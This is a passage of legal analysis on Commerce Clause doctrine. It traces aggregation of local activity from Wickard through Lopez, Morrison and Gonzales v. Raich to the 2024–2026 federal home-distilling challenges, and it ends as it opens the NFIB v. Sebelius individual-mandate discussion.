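| Findings by Congress | Surpluses obstructed trade and lowered prices | None when it passed the ban | Extensive |
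| Causal chain | Farmers who use their own wheat buy less, so the price falls | Guns lead to violence, which raises costs, deters travel and harms schooling | Violence keeps victims from work and travel and raises costs |

The wheat law had no jurisdictional element, and in 1964 the Court upheld the ban on discrimination in restaurants although Congress had made no formal findings. Jurisdictional elements and formal findings matter mainly when the regulated activity is not economic. Rehnquist came close to acknowledging this in *Morrison*, where he called the noneconomic, criminal nature of the conduct "central" to the decision in *Lopez*.

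### Why four years of evidence was not enough

For the 1994 act, Congress had already compiled the kind of record that a reader of *Lopez* might conclude it needed. Justice David Souter's dissent describes four years of hearings, reports by task forces in 21 states and eight reports by Congress and its committees. Congress had estimates that violent crime against women cost the country at least $3 billion a year and that domestic violence alone cost $5 billion to $10 billion. It also had evidence that almost half of rape victims lost their jobs or had to quit. Souter noted that when Congress banned discrimination in hotels and restaurants in 1964, it had not, as far as he knew, calculated any national total.

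Rehnquist did not dispute the figures, but answered that judges, not Congress, have the final word on whether an activity affects commerce enough to be regulated. He added that the findings relied on reasoning the Court had already rejected, because Congress had traced violent crime through each of its consequences until it reached an effect on commerce. Better data about each consequence could not help if the Court objected to the form of the argument.

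Souter complained that the majority had changed the test. From 1942 to 1995, courts had treated the size of an effect on commerce as a matter of fact and asked only whether Congress's view of it was rational. Now the majority accepted the facts but gave the effect less weight because of the kind of conduct that caused it. His description of the majority's approach is accurate. Rehnquist still wrote that courts should strike down a law only "upon a plain showing" that Congress had exceeded its powers, but the dissenters could fairly question whether the showing was plain on this point.

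### When a chain of harms proves too much

The majority's main objection to both laws was that the government's reasoning would justify almost anything. In *Lopez* the government admitted that its argument about the costs of crime would let Congress regulate all violent crime, and everything that might lead to it. Its argument about productivity would also let Congress regulate marriage, divorce and child custody, because they affect how well people work. Rehnquist reasoned that if Congress may ban whatever disrupts learning because learning affects trade, it may also regulate learning directly and impose a national curriculum on local schools.

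In *Morrison*, the Court also reasoned that if gender-motivated violence affects the economy enough for Congress to regulate it, then so must violent crime as a whole, which includes it and has larger effects. Congress could then punish every murder and assault in the country, although states have always had primary responsibility for punishing such crimes under their police power.

The harms can still be real and affect the economy. Justice Stephen Breyer's dissent in *Lopez* cited reports that four percent of high school students at least occasionally carried a gun to school, and that schooling accounted for nearly a quarter of the country's economic growth in the early twentieth century. The majority did not dispute this evidence. It could accept every link between guns, schooling and the economy and still conclude that an argument of this form leaves no limit on Congress's power.

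The objection about chains of harm also works against the wheat decision. Jackson's reasoning about competition covers home cooking as easily as home-grown feed, and he admitted privately that he could not find its limit. The length of the chain also does not reliably separate the cases the Court accepted from those it rejected. The wheat chain was short and stayed within the market that Congress was regulating. But in the civil rights cases the Court reasoned that discrimination discouraged Black Americans from traveling, and Souter observed that violence kept women from traveling and working in much the same way. The cases differ because the discrimination was by businesses, namely hotels and restaurants, and the violence was not. The majority therefore had to require economic activity, since the objection alone would not have left the older decisions standing.

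### Keeping *Wickard* by calling it economic

Rehnquist called *Wickard* perhaps the most far-reaching example of the commerce power over local activity, but he did not question it. He reviewed how Filburn used his wheat and concluded that growing it was economic activity, whereas having a gun near a school was not.

Breyer replied that the 1942 Court had looked only at an activity's effect on commerce, "whatever its nature". He was right about the text, because Jackson had not required the activity to be economic. Rehnquist drew that condition from a fact about Filburn's farm. The condition fits the facts, since Filburn ran a business, and it kept every earlier result in place, which mattered to Justice Anthony Kennedy.

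In a concurrence joined by Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, Kennedy called the ruling a "necessary though limited holding". He objected that neither Lopez nor his conduct had a commercial character, and that Congress had intruded on education, a traditional concern of the states. More than forty states already had laws against guns on or near school grounds. But he also wrote that the legal system had an immense stake in the stability of the commerce power cases, and that precedent prevented the Court from returning to an eighteenth-century idea of commerce. The majority depended on these two votes, so lawyers have good reason to read *Lopez* as narrowly as Kennedy did.

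### Whether "economic" can be defined

The dissenters' first complaint about the new requirement was that it was hard to apply. In *Morrison*, Breyer asked whether a street mugger engages in economic activity when he robs for money. A loan shark apparently does, although his threats are not themselves commercial. A restaurant owner who refuses to serve a Black customer may be acting from prejudice and losing money, yet Congress can forbid the refusal because it happens at a business. Schools are just as hard to classify. Primary and secondary schools spent $230 billion in 1990, and Breyer asked whether education would become commercial if a city paid private companies to run its schools.

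Whether an activity counts as economic depends largely on how broadly a court describes it. Carrying a gun sounds noneconomic until it is described as "disrupting a $230 billion industry". Rehnquist argued against Breyer that any activity looks commercial at a high enough level of generality, even raising children, since parents equip them with skills for the workplace. But his own test has the same problem, and neither of his opinions defines "economic" or explains how it differs from "commercial"; both use the two words almost interchangeably.

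Souter's other complaint was that the Court was reviving the categories of "production" and "indirect" effects, which it had abandoned after 1937. Comparing *Carter Coal* with *Wickard*, he wrote that the justices of 1936 knew coal strikes affect trade but kept mining out of Congress's reach because they believed in laissez-faire, the view that government should interfere in the economy as little as possible. In his view, the majority of 2000 used the word "economic" in the same way, to protect a theory of states' rights. He noted that 36 states had filed a brief supporting Brzonkala and only one had taken the other side.

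Rehnquist replied that Breyer's alternative was worse. Breyer had suggested that family law and some parts of education might lie outside the commerce power, but the majority could find nothing in his reasoning that would exclude them. Rehnquist argued that because the Constitution lists Congress's powers, there must be some powers that Congress lacks. He admitted that the line would be uncertain in some cases but argued that the Constitution requires judges to accept that uncertainty.

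The dissenters never produced a convincing example of something Congress could not regulate, and the majority never explained what made an activity economic. The new focus on economic activity also solves only part of the problem with aggregation, because it lets judges ask what kind of acts are in the class but not how broadly Congress has drawn it. Justice Clarence Thomas, concurring in *Lopez*, pointed out that Congress can make the class as broad as it likes. If guns near schools have too little effect on commerce, it can ban all weapons everywhere and count their combined effect.

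### How Congress restored the school gun ban

Congress reenacted the gun ban in 1996 with a jurisdictional element that limits it to a firearm "that has moved in or that otherwise affects interstate or foreign commerce". The Eighth Circuit upheld the new version in *United States v. Danks* (1999), as did the Ninth Circuit in *United States v. Dorsey* (2005).

The added words make little practical difference. Prosecutors usually meet such a requirement by showing that the gun was made in another state or abroad. In *Scarborough v. United States* (1977), the Supreme Court read a similar law on guns held by felons to require only that the weapon had crossed a state line at some time. Lopez's conviction would probably have stood if the new wording had been in force in 1992 and his handgun had been made outside Texas.

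It is hard to see why this element should satisfy the Constitution if the original ban did not. Carrying a gun into a school does not become economic activity because the gun was shipped from a factory years earlier, and the shipment does not make the link between school violence and trade any more direct. The best defense is that the element changes the ban's legal basis, because Congress is now regulating things that have moved in interstate commerce rather than adding up the effects of local gun possession. The element can also occasionally protect a defendant. In *United States v. Bass* (1971), which Rehnquist discussed in *Lopez*, the Court set aside a felon's conviction because prosecutors had shown that he possessed a gun but not how it was connected with interstate commerce.

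### Childcare, chemistry and a private factory

To test these rules, suppose Congress wanted to raise the income of day-care centers and limited the hours that parents could look after their own children. The economics would resemble those of the wheat quota, because parents who stay at home do not buy day care, and their combined choices reduce demand by far more than one family's could. Yet the Court would almost certainly strike down the law. Both opinions use child-rearing as an example of what Congress could control if the government's theory were right, and the Court accepted in *Morrison* that its total effect on the economy is "undoubtedly significant", so a large effect is not enough. It is harder to explain why unpaid care differs from unsold feed, but the most convincing answer is that Filburn's feed supported a business that sold milk and eggs.

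A private chemistry experiment is closer to the gun possession in *Lopez*. A retired teacher might mix compounds in a garage out of curiosity, sell nothing and throw the results away. If Congress banned this because of the danger of explosions, the government would have to argue that accidents raise medical costs, which in turn affect the national economy. The Court rejected that kind of reasoning in *Lopez*. The teacher's purchase of the chemicals would not help the government much, since Justice John Paul Stevens had argued in *Lopez* that guns are articles of commerce and that people possess them because of commercial activity, and the majority was not persuaded. Congress could still try a jurisdictional element that covered chemicals from another state.

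The answer would probably change if a chemical company ran the same experiment to develop a product. The company and its work would have the commercial character that Kennedy found missing in *Lopez*, even though it had nothing to sell yet. The answer might also change if the teacher made a substance that other people buy and sell, because the Court in *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005) defined "economics" broadly to include producing commodities.

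The third case is a factory that makes goods only for its owner. A court should readily call it economic activity when a furniture company runs a plant to make screws for its own tables. The plant employs people and buys steel, and its screws replace ones the company would otherwise buy. Filburn likewise grew feed for his own animals, and steel companies mined "captive" coal for their own use.

A workshop that supplied only its owner's household would be harder to classify. Alt, Grossman and Shapiro argue that the wheat quota applied only to commercial farms, citing the exemption for small farms. They make this argument in *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, a 2026 request to the Supreme Court on behalf of an Ohio man who wants to distill whiskey at home. This is an advocate's reading, and the 1942 opinion does not make the exemption a condition of its ruling, but the reading fits Rehnquist's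 description of Filburn's farm.

Whether courts can aggregate an activity may depend as much on the surrounding law as on the activity itself. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Hobby Distillers Association v. Alcohol and Tobacco Tax and Trade Bureau* (2025), a federal district court in Texas held in 2024 that the ban on home distilling exceeded the commerce power, partly because Congress had no comprehensive scheme for regulating the market in spirits.

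### Quotas on commercial producers

*Lopez* and *Morrison* changed very little for companies that make goods to sell, because production for sale is economic under any definition the justices discussed. Rehnquist wrote that the Court will uphold a law on economic activity that substantially affects interstate commerce, and he gave coal mining and wheat growing as examples. A quota directly changes the supply of a product and usually its price, so the government could show an effect on interstate commerce without a long chain of inferences. Congress could further protect the quota from legal challenge by limiting it to producers that sell goods or buy equipment across state lines, which would exclude few large companies.

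The purpose of a quota makes less difference than one might expect. If Congress limited the output of a chemical because it was dangerous, rather than to support its price, the government could still defend the law by citing the effect of production on the interstate market. It would not have to show that future accidents would harm trade. Under *Darby*, the motive for regulating commerce is a matter for Congress. The coal mining law on Rehnquist's list, passed in 1977, was meant to control environmental damage from surface mines. Kennedy did mention in *Lopez* that the gun ban had no evident commercial purpose, but its subject was not commercial either. Souter later warned that judging laws by their purpose would bring back the reasoning of *Hammer*.

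The government's position is weaker where a quota also covers people who are not in business. It can no longer assume that a court will add the effects of their acts to everyone else's, and it cannot rely on congressional findings alone to justify the quota. In *Morrison*, Rehnquist wrote that the Court did not need to forbid all aggregation of noneconomic activity. The Court held only that Congress may not regulate noneconomic violent crime solely because of its total effect on commerce.

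Thomas wanted to go much further and replace the substantial effects test itself. He thought it had no basis in the original Constitution, and in *Morrison* he called it "rootless and malleable". Replacing it would have put the older decisions on farm and factory production in doubt. No other justice joined his separate opinion in either case.

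## Raich, home distilling and local production inside a national scheme

*Lopez* and *Morrison* left open whether Congress, when it bans a product nationwide, can also stop someone from making a little of it at home for private use. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), a medical cannabis case, six justices sided with the federal government. The decision is still the broadest modern application of the aggregation principle. Its critics want the Court to overrule or narrow it, and they have found a test case involving an Ohio man who wants to make whiskey at home.

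### Six plants in California

In 1996 California voters legalized cannabis for patients whose doctors recommended it. Diane Monson grew her own. Two caregivers supplied Angel Raich, who was unable to grow hers, for free, and her doctor believed that stopping could kill her. According to the opinion in Gonzales v. Raich, reproduced on FindLaw, county deputies and federal drug agents came to Monson's house on August 15, 2002. The deputies concluded that she was obeying California law, but after a three-hour standoff the federal agents destroyed all six of her plants.

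The agents were enforcing the Controlled Substances Act of 1970, which makes it a crime to manufacture, distribute or possess any listed drug except as the act permits. Congress had put cannabis in the strictest of the act's five schedules, for drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use. The act allowed cannabis only in approved research, so the production quota for everyone else was zero.

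Raich and Monson sued to stop the government from enforcing the act against them. They conceded that Congress had the power to pass it and did not challenge any provision as a whole, objecting only to its application to cannabis that patients grew and used within California on a doctor's advice. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed with them and treated such patients as a class separate from the drug trade. According to Justia's *Gonzales v. Raich, 545 U.S. 1 (2005)*, this limited challenge could be answered by arguing that banning medical cultivation could be a rational part of the wider restriction.

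Justice John Paul Stevens made that reply in an opinion for five justices. Justice Antonin Scalia agreed with the result but not the reasoning. Scalia and Justice Anthony Kennedy, who joined Stevens's opinion, had both been in the five-justice majorities in *Lopez* and *Morrison*, so the government won by gaining two of those five votes. Stevens relied on a definition of economics, deference to Congress about the facts, and a rule against exempting individual cases from a valid statute. A later Court could drop any one of these and keep the others.

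### A dictionary definition of economics

Chief Justice William Rehnquist had made "economic activity" the main test in 1995 without defining it. Stevens took a definition from a 1966 edition of Webster's dictionary, which describes economics as "the production, distribution, and consumption of commodities". Growing and smoking cannabis fit that definition as production and consumption, so Monson's plants counted as economic activity, as Filburn's wheat had, although she sold nothing and ran no business.

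Read literally, the definition covers baking bread, growing tomatoes and knitting a sweater. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor objected in dissent that it would bring all productive human activity within federal reach. Justice Clarence Thomas, also dissenting, wrote that it would let Congress regulate quilting bees and potluck suppers. Stevens described the act as regulating commodities with an "established, and lucrative, interstate market", but that condition excludes very little, because almost everything people make at home has an interstate market. The definition still excludes the violence in *Morrison*, which neither produces nor consumes a commodity.

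Alt and colleagues, the lawyers for the Ohio man, overstate *Raich* when they argue that it went further and made mere possession economic, which would contradict *Lopez*. Stevens called a ban on possessing an article a rational way to regulate commerce in that article, so his reasoning did not require possession itself to be economic. The difference matters little to someone who owns a banned drug, but it matters for the law on guns near schools, because Congress was not regulating a market in guns when it passed that law.

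### Deference about the size of the effect

Stevens called the Court's task "a modest one". It had to decide only whether Congress had a "rational basis" for thinking that home-grown medical cannabis, taken together, substantially affected interstate commerce, not whether it actually did.

Stevens concluded that Congress had a rational basis for including home-grown medical cannabis in the ban. High demand would probably draw some of it into the illegal market, and police could not easily tell a plant grown under California's rules from one grown for sale in Nevada. Exempting patients might leave a "gaping hole" in the ban. Congress had made general findings about local drug activity when it passed the act but none about medical cannabis, and Stevens held that it did not need any.

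O'Connor wanted evidence that patients who grew their own cannabis had any discernible effect on the national drug market, and she wrote that the record contained none, statistical or otherwise. Kmiec's *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), an article critical of the decision, reports her complaint that the majority and Scalia had both ignored every factor in *Lopez*.

Her objection about evidence is hard to answer if judges have the final word on such effects, as Rehnquist wrote in *Morrison*. The two decisions are compatible only if judges decide what kind of activity is at issue and leave the size of its effect to Congress. That division is possible, but a definition as broad as the dictionary's leaves judges with little to decide.

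### Single cases inside a comprehensive scheme

Raich and Monson lost mainly because of a rule from *Perez*, the loan shark case. If Congress has power over a class of activities, courts may not "excise, as trivial, individual instances" of it. Stevens used this rule to distinguish *Lopez* and *Morrison*, where the challengers had each attacked an entire provision. Raich and Monson wanted the Court to exclude only a few applications of a statute they admitted was valid.

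A judge therefore begins with the class Congress chose, which in Raich was everyone who makes or possesses cannabis. A patient cannot escape federal regulation by describing a smaller class, such as sick people in California with a doctor's letter. Without such a rule, any defendant could describe a class of one and say its effect on commerce was trivial.

O'Connor replied that the rule rewards Congress for overreaching. If it is right, she wrote, *Lopez* is only a "drafting guide", because Congress could have banned guns everywhere and then defended the ban near schools as part of a larger scheme. A broad statute would be safer in court than a narrow one, even though it takes over more of the states' work. This is the best criticism of the majority opinion. The main answer is that the larger scheme must itself be within Congress's power, and that a national ban is harder to pass than a ban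 near schools. The second point relies on politics to restrain Congress, as Jackson did in 1942.

### Scalia's route through the Necessary and Proper Clause

Scalia thought the usual list of three categories was misleading. Channels, instrumentalities and goods in transit are parts of interstate commerce, so Congress can regulate them under the commerce power alone. Congress can regulate a local activity that merely affects interstate commerce only because the Necessary and Proper Clause lets it pass laws that make its regulation of interstate commerce effective.

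Justice Scalia, concurring in Raich, concluded that Congress may regulate "even noneconomic local activity" when that is a necessary part of a more general regulation of interstate commerce. Congress wanted to eliminate the interstate market in cannabis. He reasoned that banning home-grown cannabis was a reasonable means to that end, because it looks the same as any other cannabis and is "never more than an instant" from that market. He also required the means to be appropriate, and he saw no violation of state sovereignty that would make the ban inappropriate.

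Scalia's reasoning reaches further than the majority's in one respect, because it can cover local activity whether or not that activity is economic. But it also requires the local rule to serve a real regulation of interstate commerce, which the dictionary definition does not. The gun ban in *Lopez* failed on this reasoning because it was not part of a larger regulation. A federal ban on home baking would fail too, unless it were necessary to some larger regulation of the bread trade.

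### The dissents

O'Connor, joined in most of her opinion by Rehnquist and Thomas, thought the case "materially indistinguishable" from *Lopez* and *Morrison*. She wanted to protect the states' ability to experiment with their own criminal and medical laws. She would not have voted for California's policy, but she thought the Constitution left the choice to California. She noted that the wheat quota had exempted small growers, at one time those with less than 200 bushels. She therefore thought *Wickard* did not extend federal power to "the home cook's herb garden".

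Thomas (2005) rejected every ground the majority relied on. He read "commerce" narrowly and concluded that Monson had not engaged in it. Under the Necessary and Proper Clause, he argued, a ban on local cultivation must have an "obvious, simple, and direct relation" to the regulation of interstate trade, and it was not enough that Congress could reasonably think the ban useful. He saw no clear need for the ban to cover patients, because California's rules set them apart from other growers. He also argued that a ban could not be "proper" if it took over the states' police power. If Congress could regulate these two women, he wrote, it could regulate "virtually anything".

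### Wheat and cannabis compared

Stevens called the similarities with *Wickard* "striking". Raich and Monson's lawyers pointed to differences that he accepted as facts and considered legally unimportant.

| | *Wickard* (1942) | *Raich* (2005) |
|---|---|---|
| Producer | A farm that sold milk, eggs, animals and some wheat | Patients and caregivers who sold nothing |
| Amount | 239 excess bushels | Six plants, in Monson's case |
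| Federal rule | A ceiling, with a penalty on the excess | A ban, except for approved research |
| Small producers | Exempt below a threshold | Covered |
| Interstate market | Legal, and Congress wanted higher prices | Illegal, and Congress wanted to eliminate it |
| Evidence of the combined effect | An agreed summary of the wheat economy | General findings by Congress, none about medical users |
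| State law | No conflict at issue | California allowed the conduct |

Stevens treated the exemption for small farms as a choice Congress had made, not a limit on its power. He also thought Filburn's business did not distinguish the cases, because the 1942 Court had upheld the rule for wheat that was never for sale. For evidence of an effect on the interstate market, he relied on Congress's findings, as the 1942 Court had relied on the agreed facts about wheat.

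Although Stevens called the similarities "striking", the cases also differ economically. Jackson had relied on both the risk of later sale and the loss of a buyer. The first applies to cannabis as well, and Stevens relied on it, but the second works in the opposite direction. A farmer who stopped buying wheat undermined a law meant to raise its price, whereas a patient who stops buying from dealers helps a law meant to put them out of business. The government's case therefore depended mainly on leakage from patients to the illegal market, which nobody had measured. Leakage from legal growers is a realistic worry, but *Raich* is a weaker application of the 1942 reasoning than Stevens suggested.

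### Robbers, taxes and licensed shops

In *Taylor v. United States* (2016), the Court applied *Raich* to robbery. A Virginia gang had broken into the homes of suspected drug dealers, and one raid yielded jewelry, $40, two phones and a cannabis cigarette. Federal law punishes robberies that affect commerce over which the United States has jurisdiction. The defendant wanted to show that some Virginia dealers sold only local cannabis. The Court held, with only Thomas dissenting, that this made no difference, because if Congress may regulate the purely local drug trade, it may also punish people who try to rob drug dealers. Alt and colleagues correctly note that nobody had asked the Court to reconsider *Raich*, so the Court extended the result without endorsing the reasoning again.

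In 2021 Thomas raised a different problem with *Raich*, writing that federal policy since 2005 had "greatly undermined" its reasoning. The case involved Standing Akimbo, a Colorado medical cannabis business fighting a tax investigation under a rule that denies drug sellers the ordinary deductions for business expenses. The Court declined to hear it, and Thomas agreed with that decision. But he noted that Congress had repeatedly barred the Justice Department from spending money to block state medical cannabis laws, and that the department had for years told prosecutors to leave most state-licensed activity alone. He called the result a "half-in, half-out regime" and suggested that a ban on local growing might no longer be necessary to a national policy that the government had stopped pursuing consistently.

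Four cannabis businesses in Massachusetts, led by the retailer Canna Provisions, sued over the federal ban in 2023. They argued that Congress had given up on eliminating the cannabis market, and that the state's tracking of licensed plants made local cannabis easy to distinguish from the interstate supply. A federal district court dismissed the case in 2024 because *Raich* bound it. The First Circuit affirmed in May 2025, reasoning that Congress had restricted enforcement only for medical cannabis and had left the ban on the commercial, nonmedical trade intact. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in December 2025.

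We cannot infer what the justices think of *Raich* from the refusal, since they give no reasons for most refusals. The businesses were also poorly placed to argue for narrowing it, because they grew and sold cannabis for profit and a rule that protected only noncommercial conduct would not have helped them. Someone who made a legal product at home for personal use would bring a better case for deciding whether to narrow *Raich*.

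### A ban on stills at home

Federal law allows people to make beer and wine at home but not spirits. Anyone who uses a still in a house, or in a connected shed or yard, faces up to five years in prison and a $10,000 fine, and the government can seize the house. The ban dates from the 1860s and is part of the system for collecting the liquor tax, which is now generally $13.50 on a gallon that is half alcohol.

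In Texas, the Hobby Distillers Association and four of its members challenged the federal ban on home distilling. One member, Scott McNutt, had been distilling fuel alcohol legally when the federal alcohol bureau sent him a warning letter. The government defended the ban under the taxing power and the commerce power, and the district court rejected both arguments on July 10, 2024. The injunction that followed protected only McNutt, the association and its members, according to the government's later request for Supreme Court review (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*).

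On the commerce power, the Texas court applied the comprehensive-scheme argument but found that Congress had no such scheme for spirits. Congress had used the drug laws to try to control an entire market, but it had mostly taxed spirits and left much of their regulation to the states. The government did not contest this part of the ruling on appeal.

John Ream, who owns a brewery in Ohio, brought a similar suit in January 2024. He had chosen recipes and a five-gallon copper pot but had not bought the pot. A district court dismissed his case in March 2025, finding that he did not face a sufficiently real threat of prosecution. The government did not initially brief the merits on appeal, but the Sixth Circuit ordered it to do so on December 11, 2025, the day after argument. In January 2026 the government revived the commerce argument it had abandoned in the Texas case.

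The government's brief described spirits as a multibillion-dollar industry that produced more than $6 billion in excise tax in fiscal year 2024. Federal law requires distillers to obtain permits and pass background checks, and it regulates labels, advertising and bulk sales. The government argued that limits on where people may distill are part of this scheme, and that under *Raich* it did not matter that Ream would drink all his whiskey himself. The Buckeye Institute's *Supplemental Brief in Ream v. U.S. Department of Treasury* (2026) argued in reply, on Ream's behalf, that the ban could not be necessary to "a nonexistent regulation of interstate commerce".

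"Nonexistent" goes too far, given the permit and labeling rules. But those rules come largely from a 1935 law, so Congress cannot have adopted the 1860s ban to support them. Whether that history matters depends on the standard of review. Under *Raich*, a court asks whether Congress could rationally think the ban useful to the scheme. Congress easily could, since an unlicensed still in a basement escapes every federal rule on spirits. Under Thomas's test, the government would have to show a much closer connection.

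### Two appeals courts in eleven days

Neither appeals court decided the commerce question. In *McNutt v. U.S. Department of Justice*, decided on April 10, 2026, the Fifth Circuit noted that the government had declined to defend the ban under the commerce power. The court held that the taxing power did not support the ban and upheld the Texas injunction. The judges reasoned that banning the production of a taxed product reduces tax revenue, because people who would have obtained a license and paid the tax cannot do so. They also thought the government's theory had no limit. If Congress could ban distilling at home because a home might hide untaxed liquor, it could ban home businesses and remote work for the same reason.

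On April 21 the Sixth Circuit reached the opposite result in *Ream v. U.S. Department of the Treasury*. Judge Raymond Kethledge wrote that stills are easier to hide in houses than in registered distilleries, which inspectors may enter at any hour. He reasoned that many home distillers would not pay the tax and that their whiskey would replace taxed whiskey. He answered the worry about limits with the history of liquor. A House committee had estimated in 1867 that at least seven-eighths of the country's spirits escaped taxation, and he thought no comparable record existed for bread or clothing.

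That history is less clear than the opinion suggests. Alt and colleagues note that the committee mainly blamed large commercial distillers who bribed officials, and that two inspectors told it they had never found an illegal still hidden in a house. Sauer and colleagues cite other testimony to the committee about a still in a cellar, and an 1866 Treasury report of many small stills in garrets and cellars. They also date the first version of the ban to July 1866, before the committee reported, so the month of testimony that Kethledge emphasized can explain only why Congress enacted the ban again in 1868.

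### What the Supreme Court has agreed to decide

Both losing sides asked for review. The government filed its petition in *McNutt* on August 14, 2026, asking only whether the ban is a necessary and proper means of collecting taxes. On October 19, the justices agreed to hear the case. According to the Supreme Court docket, *Department of Justice, et al., Petitioner v. Scott McNutt, et al* (2026), the distillers' brief is due on January 13, 2027.

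In his petition, Ream also asks whether the Court should overrule *Raich*, or at least narrow it. His case went to the same conference of the justices on October 16, but as of late November the docket in the Supreme Court's *John Ream, Petitioner v. Department of the Treasury, et al* (2026) listed no order on it, either granting or denying review. The Court is probably holding the case until it decides *McNutt*, as the government requested, although it has not announced this.

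The government no longer defends the ban under the commerce power in either case. Sauer, Shumate and colleagues (2026), in *Brief for the Federal Respondents*, argue that the Court should not take up *Raich* in a dispute where no appeals court has ruled on the commerce question. Alt, Grossman and Shapiro (2026), in *Reply Brief for Petitioner*, answer that the government has dropped the argument without disavowing it and could raise it again. They see this as a strategy to protect a vulnerable precedent, and they may be right. But litigants often prefer a narrower argument when they have one, so the government's silence is weak evidence about whether *Raich* was correctly decided.

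If the Court upholds the ban as a tax measure, Ream will almost certainly lose without a ruling on *Raich*, because Congress needs only one valid power to enact the ban. If the Court strikes the ban down, it could send his case back to the Sixth Circuit, where the government could try to revive the commerce argument and *Raich* would still be binding.

*McNutt* could still affect production quotas. The ban depends on the Necessary and Proper Clause, as did Scalia's reasoning in *Raich*. The parties disagree about how closely judges should examine Congress's choice of means. The government says a means need only be rationally related to a listed power, or "at most" plainly adapted to it. If the justices demand evidence that the ban helps collect taxes, lawyers will ask for the same kind of evidence when Congress regulates local production under the commerce power.

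### The narrower rule

Ream's lawyers want the Court to hold that the commerce power does not extend to "local, noncommercial conduct", and that judges must seriously examine Congress's reasons. The first holding would replace the dictionary definition of economics with a test of whether the person is in business or making something to sell. Under the second, judges would no longer defer to Congress on the size of the effect on interstate commerce. Together they would also weaken the comprehensive-scheme argument, since a household could avoid a valid national statute by showing that its activity was noncommercial.

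In *Br. of R. Barnett as Amicus Curiae*, Barnett (2026), who argued *Raich* for the two patients and lost, wants the Court to overrule the decision but suggests that it could at least declare that *Raich* does not cover home distilling for personal use. Berry and Cavedon (2026), in *Brief of the Cato Institute as Amicus Curiae in Support of Petitioner*, would go much further than that narrower ruling and return to what they regard as the Commerce Clause's original meaning, under which Congress may regulate trade between people in different states but not farming or manufacturing.

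The government answers the rule itself in its January brief. It argues that spirits are interchangeable, so inspectors face the same difficulty with whiskey as with cannabis, and that home production affects the price of spirits whether or not the maker sells any. A test based on each producer's intentions would also be hard to enforce, because an officer who finds a still cannot tell whether its owner plans to drink the whiskey, give it away or sell it. Congress could respond by limiting its ban to stills above a certain size, as it once exempted small wheat farms. The challengers' rule would require some allowance of that kind, but *Raich* does not.

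### The case for and against keeping Raich

When deciding whether to overrule a precedent, the Court usually weighs the quality of its reasoning, its fit with other decisions, later legal developments and how much people rely on it. Ream's lawyers have their strongest argument on the quality of Raich's reasoning. The Constitution does not use the word "economics", and a 1966 dictionary is an odd source for the limits of a power granted in 1787. No one has fully answered O'Connor's point about the drafting guide.

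The lawyers' argument from other decisions is mixed. In the 2012 health insurance case, both Chief Justice John Roberts and the four joint dissenters described *Raich* as a case about an interstate market that Congress could not control without also controlling local activity. Neither opinion repeated the dictionary definition. This is closer to Scalia's reasoning than to Stevens's, and suggests that support for the definition has declined. But the lawyers' petition presents *United States v. Comstock* (2010), which upheld the federal detention of some sex offenders after their prison terms, as a departure from rational-basis review. Their reply brief cites the same case for having adopted the standard of necessity in *Raich*, so it is hardly good evidence that the Court abandoned that standard.

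They also rely on *Landor v. Louisiana Department of Corrections*, decided in June 2026. As they read it, a law must help carry out a listed power itself, not just the policy of a statute passed under that power. The distinction may not change much for cannabis, because the statute's policy was to eliminate an interstate trade, and regulating interstate trade is a listed power.

They say there is "little or no" reliance interest to protect, which is their weakest claim. People may not have signed contracts because of *Raich*, but prosecutors and lower courts have relied on it. The government's January brief cites the Sixth Circuit's decision upholding a federal ban on possessing child pornography. Under the new rule, a defendant who made such images at home and sold none could argue that the conduct was local and noncommercial, although a jurisdictional element in the statute might save the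 conviction. The drug laws would also be harder to enforce if every grower could claim to be supplying only themselves.

The lawyers try to limit these consequences by arguing that the Court could reject the reasoning of *Raich* without deciding whether the drug ban itself was valid. They cite the 2024 decision that ended judicial deference to agencies' readings of statutes but left earlier results in place. The Court would then not have to rule on the drug laws in a case about home distilling, but lower courts would be unsure for years about which local bans to uphold.

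The Court looks unlikely to overrule *Raich* soon. It refused the cannabis businesses' appeal in 2025 and then accepted only the government's question about taxes. A narrower reading of *Raich* is more plausible. Every justice in the majority has left the Court, Ohio and fourteen other states have supported Ream, and Scalia's concurrence would let the justices keep the result without relying on the majority's dictionary definition of economic activity.

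### Which parts of Wickard would survive

Ream's lawyers use *Wickard* against *Raich*, arguing that *Wickard* concerned commercial farms and rested on evidence of actual effects. They do not ask the Court to overrule *Wickard*. The table compares what would remain of it under their rule and under the original meaning that Berry and Cavedon propose.

| Part of the 1942 decision | Under the challengers' rule | Under Berry and Cavedon's reading |
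|---|---|---|
| Quotas on crops grown for sale | Survive | Fall, though Congress could regulate interstate sales |
| Adding up the small effects of many producers | Survives for businesses | Falls |
| Wheat fed to animals that the farmer sells | Probably still within the quota | Outside federal power |
| Flour for the farmer's own family | Uncertain | Outside federal power |
| Power over local activity "whatever its nature" | Falls | Falls |
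| Deference about the size of the effect | Much weaker | No longer relevant |

The flour's status is uncertain because a court could treat the farm as one business and count its whole harvest, or it could treat what the family ate separately. The first approach fits the challengers' description of the quota as a rule for commercial farms. It would also be easier to administer, since inspectors can measure a field more easily than they can track what a family eats.

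The challengers demand evidence and praise Jackson for relying on the agreed summary of the wheat economy. But Cushman found that Jackson had at first thought those facts inadequate. The challengers do not acknowledge that if judges seriously scrutinized the 1942 record, the wheat quota itself might fail. A modern Congress could avoid that outcome by collecting better data on how much of their own output producers use and how much they would otherwise buy.

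Companies would gain little from the narrower rule because their production is commercial. It would mainly protect people such as Monson and Ream, and perhaps a hobbyist who trains a small AI model at home and never sells access to it.

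## Limiting an activity and compelling one in NFIB v. Sebelius

The wheat quota, the school gun ban and the drug laws all restricted something people were doing. In 2010 Congress instead ordered people to buy health insurance. The Supreme Court ruled on this order, known as the individual mandate, in *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012), or *NFIB*. Five justices concluded that the commerce power could not support the mandate, but one of them, Chief Justice John Roberts, joined the four remaining justices in upholding it as a tax.

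### The duty to buy insurance

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 barred health insurers from turning sick people away or charging them more. By itself, that rule would have encouraged healthy people to put off buying insurance until they fell ill, leaving insurers with mostly sick customers and rising costs. Congress therefore required most Americans to have a minimum level of coverage from 2014. Those who went without owed a payment tied to their income. The payment could not exceed the average national premium for certain plans, according to the Fourth Circuit's *Liberty University, Inc. v. Jacob Lew* (2013).

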